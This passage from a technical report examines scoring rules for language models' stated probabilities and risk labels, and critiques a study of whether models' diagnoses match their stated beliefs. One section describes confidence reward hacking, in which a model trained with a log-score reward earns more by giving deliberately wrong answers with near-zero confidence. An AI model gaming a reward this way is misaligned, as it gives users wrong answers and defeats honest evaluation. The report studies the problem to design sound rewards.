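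The difference between the last two penalties could easily be noise. The published penalty was ahead by an average of 0.0036 across the eight conditions (95% interval −0.0020 to 0.0092), and the two tied exactly in five of them. On another dataset, with 47 classes, the larger penalty did not improve results.

The experiment also lacked a working control. Ahmadian had planned to compare the penalised score with a weighted mixture of the Brier score and the error rate, expecting the mixture to lack superiority. But the mixture was the penalised score multiplied by a constant, and it had superiority at every weight tested except zero. The results therefore can't show whether superiority helps or whether any extra weight on errors would do the same. Selecting networks by error rate alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.7001, almost the same as the 0.7006 from selecting by macro-F1 itself, so anyone who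 mainly wants accurate labels can track the error rate and report an ordinary proper score next to it.

### Labels that the model states separately

PBS and PLL treat the class with the highest probability as the label. This works for an image classifier that has no other label, but a language model can write a label that differs from its most probable class. Suppose it gives a patient a 20% chance of a mild course of illness, 50% of a moderate one and 30% of a severe one, but labels the case "severe". If the course is moderate, PBS adds no penalty, although the label the doctor read was wrong. If the course is severe, PBS adds the penalty, although the label was right.

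Evaluations based on token probabilities can have the same gap. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models how confident climate experts were in various claims. It computed the token probabilities of four answer letters and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. This avoids problems with badly formatted answers, but the label cannot disagree with the probabilities because it is chosen from them.

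For a language model, then, PBS and PLL can diagnose poor probabilities and wrong top classes. To cover a separately stated label, the score has to include that label. If the model states the label a and the probabilities p_1, …, p_c, a joint score is

J = Brier score + λ if a is not the true class.

For a model that believes q_1, …, q_c, the expected score is

Σ (p_j − q_j)² + 1 − Σ q_j² + λ(1 − q_a).

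The stated probabilities appear only in the first sum and the label appears only in the last term, so for any λ above zero, the best report is the true belief together with its most likely class. If two classes tie for most likely, either label is equally good.

If the probabilities reported in the example are the model's actual estimates and λ is 1, the expected score is 0.62 + 0.70 = 1.32 for the label "severe" and 0.62 + 0.50 = 1.12 for "moderate". The contradictory label therefore lowers the expected score by 0.20, which is λ times the difference between the two probabilities.

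Superiority requires a much larger penalty when the label is separate from the probabilities. A response with the right label can still put a probability of 1 on a wrong class and get a Brier score of 2, while a response with a wrong label but perfect probabilities scores only λ. Ranking every right label ahead of every wrong one would therefore require λ to exceed 2. There is little reason to insist on this for diagnosis. Reporting the two parts of J separately is more informative, since readers can't tell from the total whether the label or the probabilities caused a bad score.

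The joint score can also handle errors that differ in severity. An evaluator can replace the fixed penalty with L(a, y), the penalty for choosing label a when the outcome is y. The expected score still separates into a term for the probability and a term for the label, and the best label is the one with the lowest expected penalty under the model's belief.

Similar scores already serve as rewards in training, but for a model that states one answer and its confidence in that answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its confidence. If an answer has a chance r of being correct and the model states r honestly, the average reward is

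r − r(1 − r) = r².

The reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with this reward gave an ECE of 0.03 on questions that require combining several documents, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%).

The choice of scoring rule matters more in this format than in the joint score. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with almost no confidence, earns about 0, so the model can score higher by giving a wrong answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and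 show that it can occur in training on practical datasets.

The Brier version has the same problem if its weight exceeds the reward for a correct answer. With a reward of 1 and a weight of 2, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, again less than a deliberately wrong one. The joint score avoids this, even in its logarithmic form, because it grades the probabilities of all the classes regardless of the label, so choosing a wrong label can't improve the score for the probabilities. However, the model has to state a probability for every class, which is practical for a few risk outcomes but not for open questions.

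Even with equal weights, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer given with zero confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suspected that this overlap makes training less stable. Their alternative reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, so it satisfies superiority, though they do not use that term. Training search agents with rewards of this kind cut ECE by up to 68% compared with baseline methods, and accuracy under the alternative reward was competitive. These results concern confidence in an answer and do not show whether the models' separately stated risk labels would match their probabilities.

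### Own-belief regret

The label part of the joint score depends on the patient's outcome. Own-belief regret replaces that outcome with the model's stated probability, so an evaluator needs to know the penalty for each type of error but not the outcome.

Suppose that, for the six patients labelled "low" or "high" earlier, a miss carries a penalty of 3 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. The decision threshold is then 25%.

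| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Chosen label | low | low | low | high | high | high |
| Expected cost of "low" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| Expected cost of "high" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Own-belief regret | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only patient C has any regret. By the model's own estimate, the label "low" costs 1.05 on average and "high" would have cost 0.65.

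In general, the regret of a label on the wrong side of the threshold t is (F + M) × |p − t|, where F is the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. For patient C this is 4 × 0.10. Regret therefore depends on the units used for F and M. Dividing both losses by F + M removes this dependence. The loss is then t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss, and the regret is the distance between the stated probability and the threshold. Wang and colleagues scale regret in the same way when they compare a model's confidence with its decision to answer or abstain.

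With scaled costs, an evaluator who doesn't know the model's threshold can calculate the total regret at every possible threshold. For the six patients, it is 0.35 at a threshold of 10%, 0.10 at 25% and 0.20 at 50%. Its minimum is 0.05, at thresholds between 30% and 35%. This minimum comes from the inverted pair, C and D, whose labels require thresholds at least 0.05 apart. The minimum is zero exactly when there are no inverted pairs. It measures the conflict in units of probability, so it would be much larger if the probabilities for C and D were 0.70 and 0.10.

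Suppose a user applies a threshold t to the stated probabilities, with the same scaled penalties of t for each false alarm and 1 − t for each miss. The average penalty for one patient over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score, (p − y)², as Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) explain in *Weighted Brier Score*. If the stated probability is 0.30 and the event happens, the user misses it at every threshold above 0.30, and the average penalty is 0.245, half of 0.49. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so 95% counts as much as 5%, although few doctors would wait for 95% before acting on a possible heart attack. Zhu and colleagues propose giving more weight to the thresholds that patients and doctors would use. One of their weightings peaks at one in eight, which corresponds to a miss being seven times as bad as a false alarm.

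Both versions assess the decisions a user could base on the numbers, whereas own-belief regret assesses the label the model chose. Own-belief regret also depends on when the model states its probability. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates two possible errors: the stated belief can shift when the model faces a decision, or the model can misapply the payoffs. Its design therefore first asks for a probability in a prompt without actions or payoffs and averages five answers. It then opens a new conversation with the same evidence and asks for a probability and an action together.

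Suppose the first probability is 0.35, the second is 0.20 and the label is "low". At a threshold of 25%, the second probability gives no regret, but the first gives a regret of 0.40 with the costs in the table. An evaluator should calculate regret from both probabilities, because regret from the second alone would not show that the model changed its estimate when it had to decide.

### Scores for ordered categories

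The Brier score treats all wrong classes alike, even when some are much closer to the truth. Suppose a patient's illness turns out to be mild. One forecast gave 50% to mild and 50% to moderate, and another gave 50% to mild and 50% to severe. Both have a Brier score of 0.5, although the second was further off.

The ranked probability score (RPS) corrects this. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. For K ordered categories,

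RPS = Σ (P_k − O_k)², summed over k = 1, …, K − 1.

P_k is the stated probability that the outcome is in category k or lower, and O_k is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. For the mild course, the first forecast scores (0.5 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.25, and the second scores (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 0.50. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) likewise notes that the RPS penalises probability far from the true category more heavily than probability next to it.

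Each term is a two-class Brier score for whether the outcome is in category k or lower, so the best report for that term is the cumulative probability the forecaster believes. These cumulative probabilities determine the probability of each category, so the RPS is strictly proper. With two categories, the RPS has only one term and equals (p − y)².

The RPS is not superior, however. If the first category is true, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has the right top class but gets a worse score (0.54) than (0.49, 0.51, 0), which has the wrong top class and scores 0.26. Like the Brier score, the RPS is also unaffected by any label that the model states separately.

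The FIRM score (Fixed Risk Multicategory) grades the label instead. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths developed it for weather warnings at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology (*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, 2022). Its users choose the cutoffs between the categories, a weight for each cutoff and a risk parameter α. If the weather exceeds a cutoff but the forecast was below it, the forecast is a miss, and the penalty is α times the cutoff's weight. The reverse is a false alarm, with a penalty of 1 − α times the weight. If α is 0.75, a miss is penalised three times as much as a false alarm at the same cutoff.

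Taggart and colleagues illustrate this with rainfall cutoffs of 50 and 100 mm a day, weighted 1 and 4, and a risk parameter of 0.75. The penalties are as follows.

| Forecast | No warning conditions | Heavy rain | Very heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy rain | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

The formula F/(F + M) gives a decision threshold of 1 − α at every cutoff, where α is the risk parameter. In this example, the threshold is 25%, so the best label is the highest category with a more than 25% chance of being reached or exceeded. The weights do not change which label is best, but they make errors at the 100 mm cutoff count for more in the total.

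This label may differ from the most likely category. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of "no warning", 25% of "heavy rain" and 15% of "very heavy rain". The chance of exceeding 50 mm is 40%, which is enough for a warning, but the chance of exceeding 100 mm is only 15%. "Heavy rain" is the best forecast because its expected penalty is 0.60, compared with 0.75 for "no warning" and 1.00 for "very heavy rain". PBS would take "no warning" as the label because it is the most likely category.

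Taggart and colleagues applied the score to two years of forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. The automated system and the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, had similar average scores, with no statistically significant difference. But misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the official forecasts' penalty.

Their data also show that the label with the least own-belief regret isn't always the best one in practice. The official forecasts overstated the chance of heavy rain, and their score would have improved by 7% if warnings had required a stated probability above 34% instead of 25%. A forecaster using the higher cutoff would issue better warnings but show regret whenever the stated probability was between 25% and 34%. Own-belief regret measures whether a label follows from the stated probability, and if that probability is wrong,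 a label that contradicts it may do less harm.

For risk labels, the outcome is usually an event that happens or doesn't, rather than a quantity such as rainfall. Taggart and colleagues cover this case with a variant for labels such as a "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning. Up to a constant factor, the penalty at each cutoff θ between two labels is θ if the label is above the cutoff and the event does not happen, and 1 − θ if the label is below the cutoff and the event happens. A label above the cutoff is then the better choice when the believed probability exceeds θ, so the best label is the one whose range contains that probability.

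With the lipid guideline's cutoffs of 3%, 5% and 10%, the penalty is 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.18 for a "high" label on a patient who stays well, and 0.97 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 2.82 for a "low" label on a patient who has the event. Own-belief regret also applies in this case. If a model's reported probability is 6% and its label is "high", the label is on the wrong side of the 10% cutoff only, and the regret is 0.04. If the probability is 2% instead, the "high" label is on the wrong side of all three cutoffs, and the regret is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.12.

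Some warnings depend on both how severe an event would be and how likely it is. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) extends the FIRM approach to these warnings by using categories of severity and certainty. If a model's "high risk" label combines severity with likelihood, such a score fits the label better than one based on likelihood alone.

### Order across cases

None of these scores tests label-order consistency when applied to one case at a time. PBS and PLL can't reveal an inverted pair on a yes-or-no question because they derive every label from its probability with the same 50% threshold. The joint score includes separately stated labels, but it adds up probability errors and label errors independently.

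Suppose patients C and D both have a heart attack. The model gave C a probability of 0.35 and the label "low", and D a probability of 0.30 and the label "high". Swapping the labels would remove the inversion but leave the total joint score unchanged, because the errors in the probabilities would be the same and there would still be exactly one miss. The total also stays the same when labels are swapped between any two patients with the same outcome and the same penalties for a wrong label.

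Own-belief regret links each label to its own probability, but a model that consistently applies the wrong threshold can have regret without any inverted pairs. To test whether the labels follow the order of the probabilities, an evaluator has to compare cases, either by counting inverted pairs or by checking whether any single threshold brings the total regret to zero.

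## Testing stated probabilities against diagnostic decisions

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether any roughly rational decision-maker could believe the probabilities a model states and still make the same diagnoses as the model. Their test uses patients' outcomes, which counting inverted pairs ignores. Unlike own-belief regret, it doesn't require knowing how serious each kind of error is. They later revised the paper as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, and some of the results changed.

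### A roughly rational agent

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Hardly anyone meets that standard, so Yamin and colleagues allow for some randomness. Their agent chooses the action a with the largest value of

Σ_θ P(θ | x) · u(a, θ) + ε_a.

Here x is the description of the patient, θ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and P(θ | x) is the agent's belief. The utility u(a, θ) measures how good action a is in state θ, and ε_a is a random disturbance. The important assumption is that the disturbances are unrelated to the patient, the outcome and the belief.

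Suppose a false alarm has a utility of −1, a miss has −2, and a correct decision has 0. If the agent believes there is a 30% chance of disease, diagnosing it has an expected utility of −0.7 and ruling it out has −0.6, so a small disturbance can change the decision. At a 2% chance, the expected utilities are −0.98 and −0.04, so only a large disturbance can produce a positive diagnosis.

Economists call a slightly broader version of this model perturbed utility maximisation. The agent chooses a probability q_a for each action so as to maximise

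Σ_a q_a · U_a − C(q),

where U_a is the expected utility of action a and C is a convex penalty that usually makes it costly to choose one action with certainty. If C is β Σ q_a ln q_a, the result is the softmax function, with q_a proportional to exp(U_a / β). As β approaches zero, the agent becomes perfectly rational.

People often overweight small probabilities or avoid risks, and some researchers have reported similar behaviour in language models. Yamin and colleagues therefore also let the agent replace each probability p with a distorted version w(p), as long as w rises with p, so a model that acts on 30% as if it were 40% can still pass their tests.

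### What the agent's choices must look like

A model might state a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnose the disease in 40 of them and rule it out in 60. If 30% is its real belief, the model faces the same choice for every patient, and only random disturbances in its decisions separate the 40 from the 60. Since those disturbances are unrelated to whether a patient has the disease, the disease should be equally common in both groups, apart from sampling error. If 24 of the 40 have it but only 6 of the 60 do, the decisions contain information about the patients that the stated 30% leaves out.

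The action and the outcome must be statistically independent given the stated probability, which Yamin and colleagues write as a ⊥ θ | p. A model can meet this condition without being calibrated. If 20 of the 40 and 30 of the 60 had the disease, the model would pass because the rate is 50% in both groups, even though the stated 30% would be far too low.

The second consequence is that the share of positive diagnoses must stay level or rise as the stated probability rises. With F and M as before, the advantage of "yes" over "no" is p(F + M) − F, which rises with p. The agent says "yes" unless the disturbances outweigh this advantage, and a larger advantage is harder to outweigh. Shares of 5%, 40% and 90% at stated probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% pass this monotonicity test, but shares of 5%, 40% and 25% fail it. The test is more lenient than label-order consistency because the disturbances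 can cause a few inverted pairs.

The revised paper adds that when the costs are unknown, black-box testing can show nothing beyond what these two tests show. To see why in the case of two actions, suppose that the outcome gives no further information about the action once p is known, and that the share of "yes" answers rises with p along some curve s(p). An agent could produce the same answers by drawing a new random threshold for each patient, with probability s(p) that the threshold is at or below p, and saying "yes" when its belief reaches the threshold. This agent fits the formula above, believes exactly what the model stated and produces the same pattern of probabilities, actions and outcomes, so no further test on those three quantities could rule it out.

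An evaluator who knows the costs, or who has several different decisions about the same patient, can test more.

### The diagnosis experiment

Yamin and colleagues used four medical tasks:

- **Heart disease.** The cases came from more than 100,000 patient encounters at Columbia University Medical Center, with electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound results. The question was whether the patient had moderate or greater structural heart disease.
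- **Diabetes.** The cases came from a large US telephone survey, and the question was whether the respondent had diabetes or prediabetes.
- **Fever and crying.** A leading expert in paediatric medicine built two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with the probabilities that link them. One concerned fever in children, and the other asked whether a crying infant had colic.

For the two public datasets, the researchers estimated the true probability of disease from patients with the same characteristics, using only combinations of characteristics with at least 100 patients in the February version. They described each case in a sentence, for example that a patient is male, is aged 50 to 69 and has a prolonged QRS interval on the electrocardiogram.

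The models were GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All were released in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. Each model received 200 cases per task, each repeated five times, for a total of 1,000 observations for each of the 16 combinations of model and task.

The researchers asked the model for the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" in one conversation. In a separate conversation, they asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They combined the two answers about the decision into one of three actions: diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The decision prompt did not specify how serious each kind of error would be or mention any consequence of deferring.

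### Independence of action and outcome

Yamin and colleagues measured violations of independence by conditional mutual information, I(A; θ | p). This is how much knowing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the action, on average, among cases with the same stated probability. It is zero if the outcome and action are independent among those cases. The estimates ranged from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.42 for Llama on crying. All 16 confidence intervals lay above zero, so the researchers rejected independence in every combination.

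To show how large the violations were, they trained decision trees to predict a model's action, first from its stated probability alone and then from the probability and the true outcome together. Predicting the outcome from the action would test the same independence, because the relation is symmetric. The table shows how much adding the outcome reduced logarithmic loss, in percent, in the February version. The averages were calculated from the individual results.

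| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Crying | 14.8 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Fever | 12.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 22.8 | 12.2 |
| Diabetes | 2.8 | 0.2 | 12.3 | −2.4 | 3.2 |
| Average | 11.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5, whose average gain at the high setting was less than half that at the minimal setting. The gains vary at least as much between tasks as between models. DeepSeek has both the highest figure in the table and the lowest, which is negative because adding the outcome made predictions slightly worse on new cases.

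Twelve of the 16 intervals for these gains were entirely above zero. In the revised version, which used random forests, a different tree method, only eight were, and the interval for DeepSeek on crying was below zero. The prediction results therefore support a weaker conclusion than "rejected in all 16".

The two measures also differ sharply in one case, Llama on crying. With three possible actions, the uncertainty about an action is at most ln 3, or 1.10 in natural-log units. If knowing the outcome really reduced this uncertainty by 0.42 units, an ideal predictor could reduce its loss by at least 38%. The trees reduced it by 0.6%, with an interval that included zero. Either the trees failed to capture almost all of a very strong relationship between a few simple variables, or the estimate of 0.42 is much too high.

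The second explanation is more likely, partly because of the repetitions. Suppose a model states 35% for only two patients, and answers "yes" for the one who has the disease and "no" for the one who doesn't. Repeating each case five times produces ten rows in which the action matches the outcome perfectly, all from two patients. Yamin and colleagues kept repetitions of a case together when they trained and tested the trees, but don't describe doing so for the information estimate.

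The estimator can also be biased. In this experiment, it compares each observation with its three nearest neighbours. *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) describes an upward bias in an estimator of this type, which can give a positive value when the true value is zero. A confidence interval that excludes zero is therefore not enough to reject independence. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) reports that using more neighbours reduces the variance, which matters more than bias for testing.

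The confidence intervals came from 500 bootstrap samples, each drawn from the observations with replacement, so some observations appear several times in a sample. These duplicates can look like fine structure in the data. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) reports an experiment in which a three-neighbour estimator was wrong by a factor of four on average when applied to bootstrapped samples of 200 points. That experiment estimated ordinary mutual information, so the size of the error may be different here.

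A better check would be to shuffle the outcomes many times among cases with similar average stated probabilities, keeping the five repetitions of each case together, and recalculate the estimate after each shuffle. The shuffled estimates show what values to expect if the action and outcome are unrelated among cases with the same stated probability. An original estimate well above nearly all of them would be good evidence of a violation.

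Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that conditional independence is untestable without further assumptions when the variable held fixed is continuous. Any test that reliably limits false alarms has no real power against any alternative. Sutherland showed in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) that part of this limit disappears if control of false alarms need only hold for each distribution as the sample grows. Such a test can eventually detect all dependence above a chosen size, but no such test can detect every possible dependence.

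This matters less for language models that state round numbers. If a model gives many patients a probability of exactly 30%, an evaluator can compare actions and outcomes within that group without assuming anything about neighbouring values.

### Controlling for the patient's description

A violation might also arise because the model has special preferences about certain patients. Yamin and colleagues therefore repeated the prediction exercise with the patient's characteristics included in both sets of trees. In the February version, the average gain from adding the outcome fell from 7.3% to 4.5%, and on diabetes it fell almost to zero. Twelve of the 16 intervals still lay above zero, which the researchers took as evidence of inconsistency that the patient's characteristics do not explain.

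That conclusion doesn't follow. A model receives only the description, so among patients with identical descriptions, its choices can't be related to who has the disease. If the trees used the whole description perfectly, adding the outcome would give no gain for any model, however irrational. A positive gain must mean that the trees, trained on only 200 distinct cases, missed some of the evidence the model had used, and that the outcome served as a rough substitute for it. This comparison therefore can't distinguish special preferences from beliefs that the stated probability fails to express.

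### Do choices rise with the probability?

For the monotonicity test, the researchers sorted the cases into bins by stated probability and compared the share of each action between bins. They counted a violation when an action's share fell from a lower bin to a higher one and the drop was significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

In the February version, choices between "yes" and "no" had no significant violations in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where half of the comparisons went the wrong way. In the revision, the choices were strictly monotone in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition. The change from diabetes to fever suggests that the result for any one task is not very stable.

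Decisions to defer were less consistent with the stated probabilities. As the probability rises, the agent should move from ruling the disease out to deferring, and then to diagnosing it. In the February version, 30% of the comparisons between deferring and ruling the disease out showed significant violations for DeepSeek on heart disease, and for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on fever. GPT-5 with high reasoning had none in any comparison.

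The deferral results require the extra assumption that the ratio between the chances of any two actions does not depend on which other actions are available. A rational agent can violate this assumption if its disturbances for two actions are correlated. The models also probably did not treat deferral as an action with benefits and drawbacks, since they only answered whether they could decide.

Using five bins makes the test easy to read but can hide reversals within a bin. Suppose one bin covers stated probabilities from 20% to 40%, with half its patients at 25% and half at 35%. If the model diagnoses the disease in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, the bin's average diagnosis rate is 40%, which looks regular between a lower bin at 10% and a higher one at 90%. With 200 distinct cases, each bin holds about 40, so narrower bins would hold few cases each. Counting inverted pairs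 among averaged answers would reveal such reversals, though it would need the correction for noise described earlier.

The significance test may also report too many violations. If it treats the five answers about each patient as independent, it uses a sample size of 200 for a bin with only about 40 patients.

### Recalibration, total probability and announced scores

Yamin and colleagues checked whether poor calibration could explain the failed independence tests. They applied isotonic regression, which replaces stated probabilities with observed frequencies without reversing the order of any two cases. Independence still failed in all 16 combinations, and the estimated violation rate rose in 15 of them. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease, the rate rose from 0.08 to 0.33.

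A strictly increasing adjustment can't change the true amount of conditional information, because anyone who knows the adjusted number can recover the original. Isotonic regression can change it by merging different stated probabilities into one value. If a model states 30% for some patients and 40% for others, and both become 35%, its decisions can then indicate which group a patient came from. This merging probably explains part of the increase. The rest may come from the estimator, which assumes smoothly varying values, whereas isotonic regression produces large groups of identical ones.

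Another check concerned the probabilities alone. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of disease must equal the average of the chances in each subgroup, weighted by the size of the subgroup:

P(θ | x) = Σ_j P(θ | x, z in group j) · P(z in group j | x).

Suppose a model reports that 40% of patients like this one have a prolonged QRS interval. It puts the chance of heart disease at 50% for those patients and 30% for the others. The overall chance should then be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30, or 38%. If the model reports 30% when asked directly for the overall chance, the two figures differ by eight percentage points.

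The language models' gaps were typically much larger than those of an ordinary statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently better than the others, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. An agent whose probabilities don't add up can still act sensibly on each one, so the two kinds of test measure different properties.

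The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be graded by squared error. The first column of the next table shows the average standard deviation of repeated answers to the standard prompt. The other columns show the typical distance (root mean square) between a case's average answer under the standard prompt and its average answer under each alternative prompt.

| Model | Spread of repeated answers | Squared error announced | Absolute error announced | Told to use Bayesian reasoning |
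|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5, high | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.266 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.203 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that for every model except Llama, announcing a score changed the answers about as much as asking again. The comparison slightly favors this conclusion because averages of five answers vary less than single answers. If the new prompt had no effect, the distance between the averages should be only about 0.63 times the spread of single answers. This expected distance is 0.056 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, close to the observed 0.070, and 0.057 for DeepSeek, well below the observed 0.095.

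Absolute error is not a proper score. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports r has an expected absolute error of 0.3 + 0.4r, so the best report is 0%. A model optimising this score would move every probability to 0% or 100%. The stronger models barely changed their answers, which suggests that they were reporting an estimate rather than trying to optimise the announced score. Llama's answers changed a lot, but by the same amount under both scores, so it was probably reacting to the added wording.

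The squared-error prompt did not improve accuracy either. Averaged over the four models, the typical distance from the true probability was 0.25 with or without it, and 0.27 with the instruction to use Bayesian reasoning. Llama's distance under the standard prompt was 0.34. Answering 50% every time would give a distance of 0.29 if the true probabilities were evenly spread.

### Noise in a single stated number

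The independence test treats the stated probability as the model's belief itself. If the stated probability is a noisy report of that belief, a coherent model can fail the test.

Suppose a model correctly believes that half of its patients have a 20% chance of disease and the other half have a 40% chance. It diagnoses the disease when its belief exceeds 30%. When asked for a number, it gives its belief half of the time and rounds to 30% the other half. Among the patients with a stated 30%, those with a positive diagnosis have the disease 40% of the time and the rest have it 20% of the time. The diagnosis therefore gives information about the disease that the stated probability doesn't, even though the model acted on its belief in every case.

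This problem is well known in other fields. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that when researchers control for a poorly measured variable, a second variable often appears to add information when it does not. In some of their simulations, nearly every test gave this false result. They also found that larger samples make the error more likely. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* confirms this but corrects another of their findings.

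The experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of how much noise could explain. Repeated answers about the same case had an average standard deviation of about 0.10, ranging from 0.04 for Llama on diabetes to 0.17 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on crying. The estimate assumes that a model's beliefs are correct and evenly spread between 0 and 1, that the model always acts on a 50% threshold, and that only the stated number is noisy. Under these assumptions, knowing the outcome improves predictions of the model's action by about 2% if the standard deviation is 0.10, and by about 6% if it is 0.17.

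The reported gain for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was 14.8% on crying and 16.4% on heart disease. The standard deviation between answers on heart disease was only 0.08, which would explain a gain of about 1%. Random variation is therefore unlikely to account for the largest violations, but it could account for much of the smaller ones. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on fever, it would explain about 2 points of the 4.7% gain.

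Averaging the five stated probabilities before running the test would reduce the gain due to noise to about a fifth of its size. Yamin and colleagues averaged repetitions to compare prompts but do not report doing so for the independence test. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same four tasks, used stated probabilities to infer the costs that best explain each model's decisions. Checks showed that noise and different ways of asking did not change those results much, but this doesn't settle whether noise caused the failures of independence.

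Averaging also can't remove errors that occur every time, such as a tendency to avoid extreme numbers in some kinds of cases. Smolin and Wilder address this by treating the belief as a hidden quantity and inferring it from a model's answers to several different prompts. When beliefs were measured this way, knowing the outcome typically added little to predictions of capable models' actions. Their models and most of their tasks differed from the earlier ones, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the earlier violations came from relying on one number.

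A single probability may also be the wrong way to represent a model's belief. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) prompted models for the lowest and highest defensible probabilities. On question-answering tasks, these ranges matched the models' choices better than single probabilities did. A model might state 30% for two patients when its range is 25–35% for one and 5–60% for the other, and then make different decisions about them. This would violate independence only if the width of the range also helped predict the disease, for instance because patients with sparse records had the disease more often than their stated probabilities implied.

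### How small the deviations are

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models deviate from rational decision-making, though only mildly for many models and tasks. Wilder, one of the researchers, writes in *do llms have beliefs* that strong models come "pretty close (though not 100%)" to meeting the conditions. Wilder therefore finds it useful to describe them as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks with one unknown fact and a short list of actions.

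The results for GPT-5 with high reasoning support this reading. The model had the lowest average gain in the February version and no significant violation of monotonicity. But its gain on the crying task was 11.5%, far above Llama's 0.6%, and its deviation there is hard to call small.

Llama's low figure does not show that its probabilities were better measures of its beliefs. A model can pass the independence test because its decisions have little to do with who has the disease, so the outcome can't help predict them. Yamin and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that picks its actions at random and separately states random probabilities. It passes the independence test, and it also passes the monotonicity test because its share of positive diagnoses is the same at every stated probability.

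## Experiments on risk categories and decisions to act

The most direct test would be to ask a model for a risk label and a probability on the same cases and grade the two together, for example with the joint score J. Searches of recent preprints found no study that does this or applies another modified scoring rule to both. The available experiments test related outputs instead: ratings of danger, words for probabilities, or decisions to answer, bet or back down.

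*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) may be the closest match to this report's topic. In it, models classify patients as HIGH or LOW risk, and the probability measured is the token probability of "HIGH". The two words, including variants in capitalization and spacing, together had at least 98% of the probability in every run, so other answers hardly mattered. However, this token probability is not the model's estimate of the chance that the patient will come to harm, and it can't contradict a label that is simply the more probable word.

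*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compares models' risk labels with empirical risk scores instead of the models' own probabilities. Five models sorted 39 types of merchant into five levels of risk. All of them put grocery stores in the lowest level, and the empirical scores generally rose with the level, but some models put merchants with low scores in the highest one. Those labels are probably wrong, though they contradict the model only if it would also state a low probability for the same merchants, which the study didn't test.

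### Ratings of danger

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, asked six models to rate danger from 0 to 100 and to make a decision in the same situation. There were three tasks:

- **Clinical triage.** The model watched a simulated patient's vital signs over 9 to 12 steps, rated the patient's risk and chose a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent).
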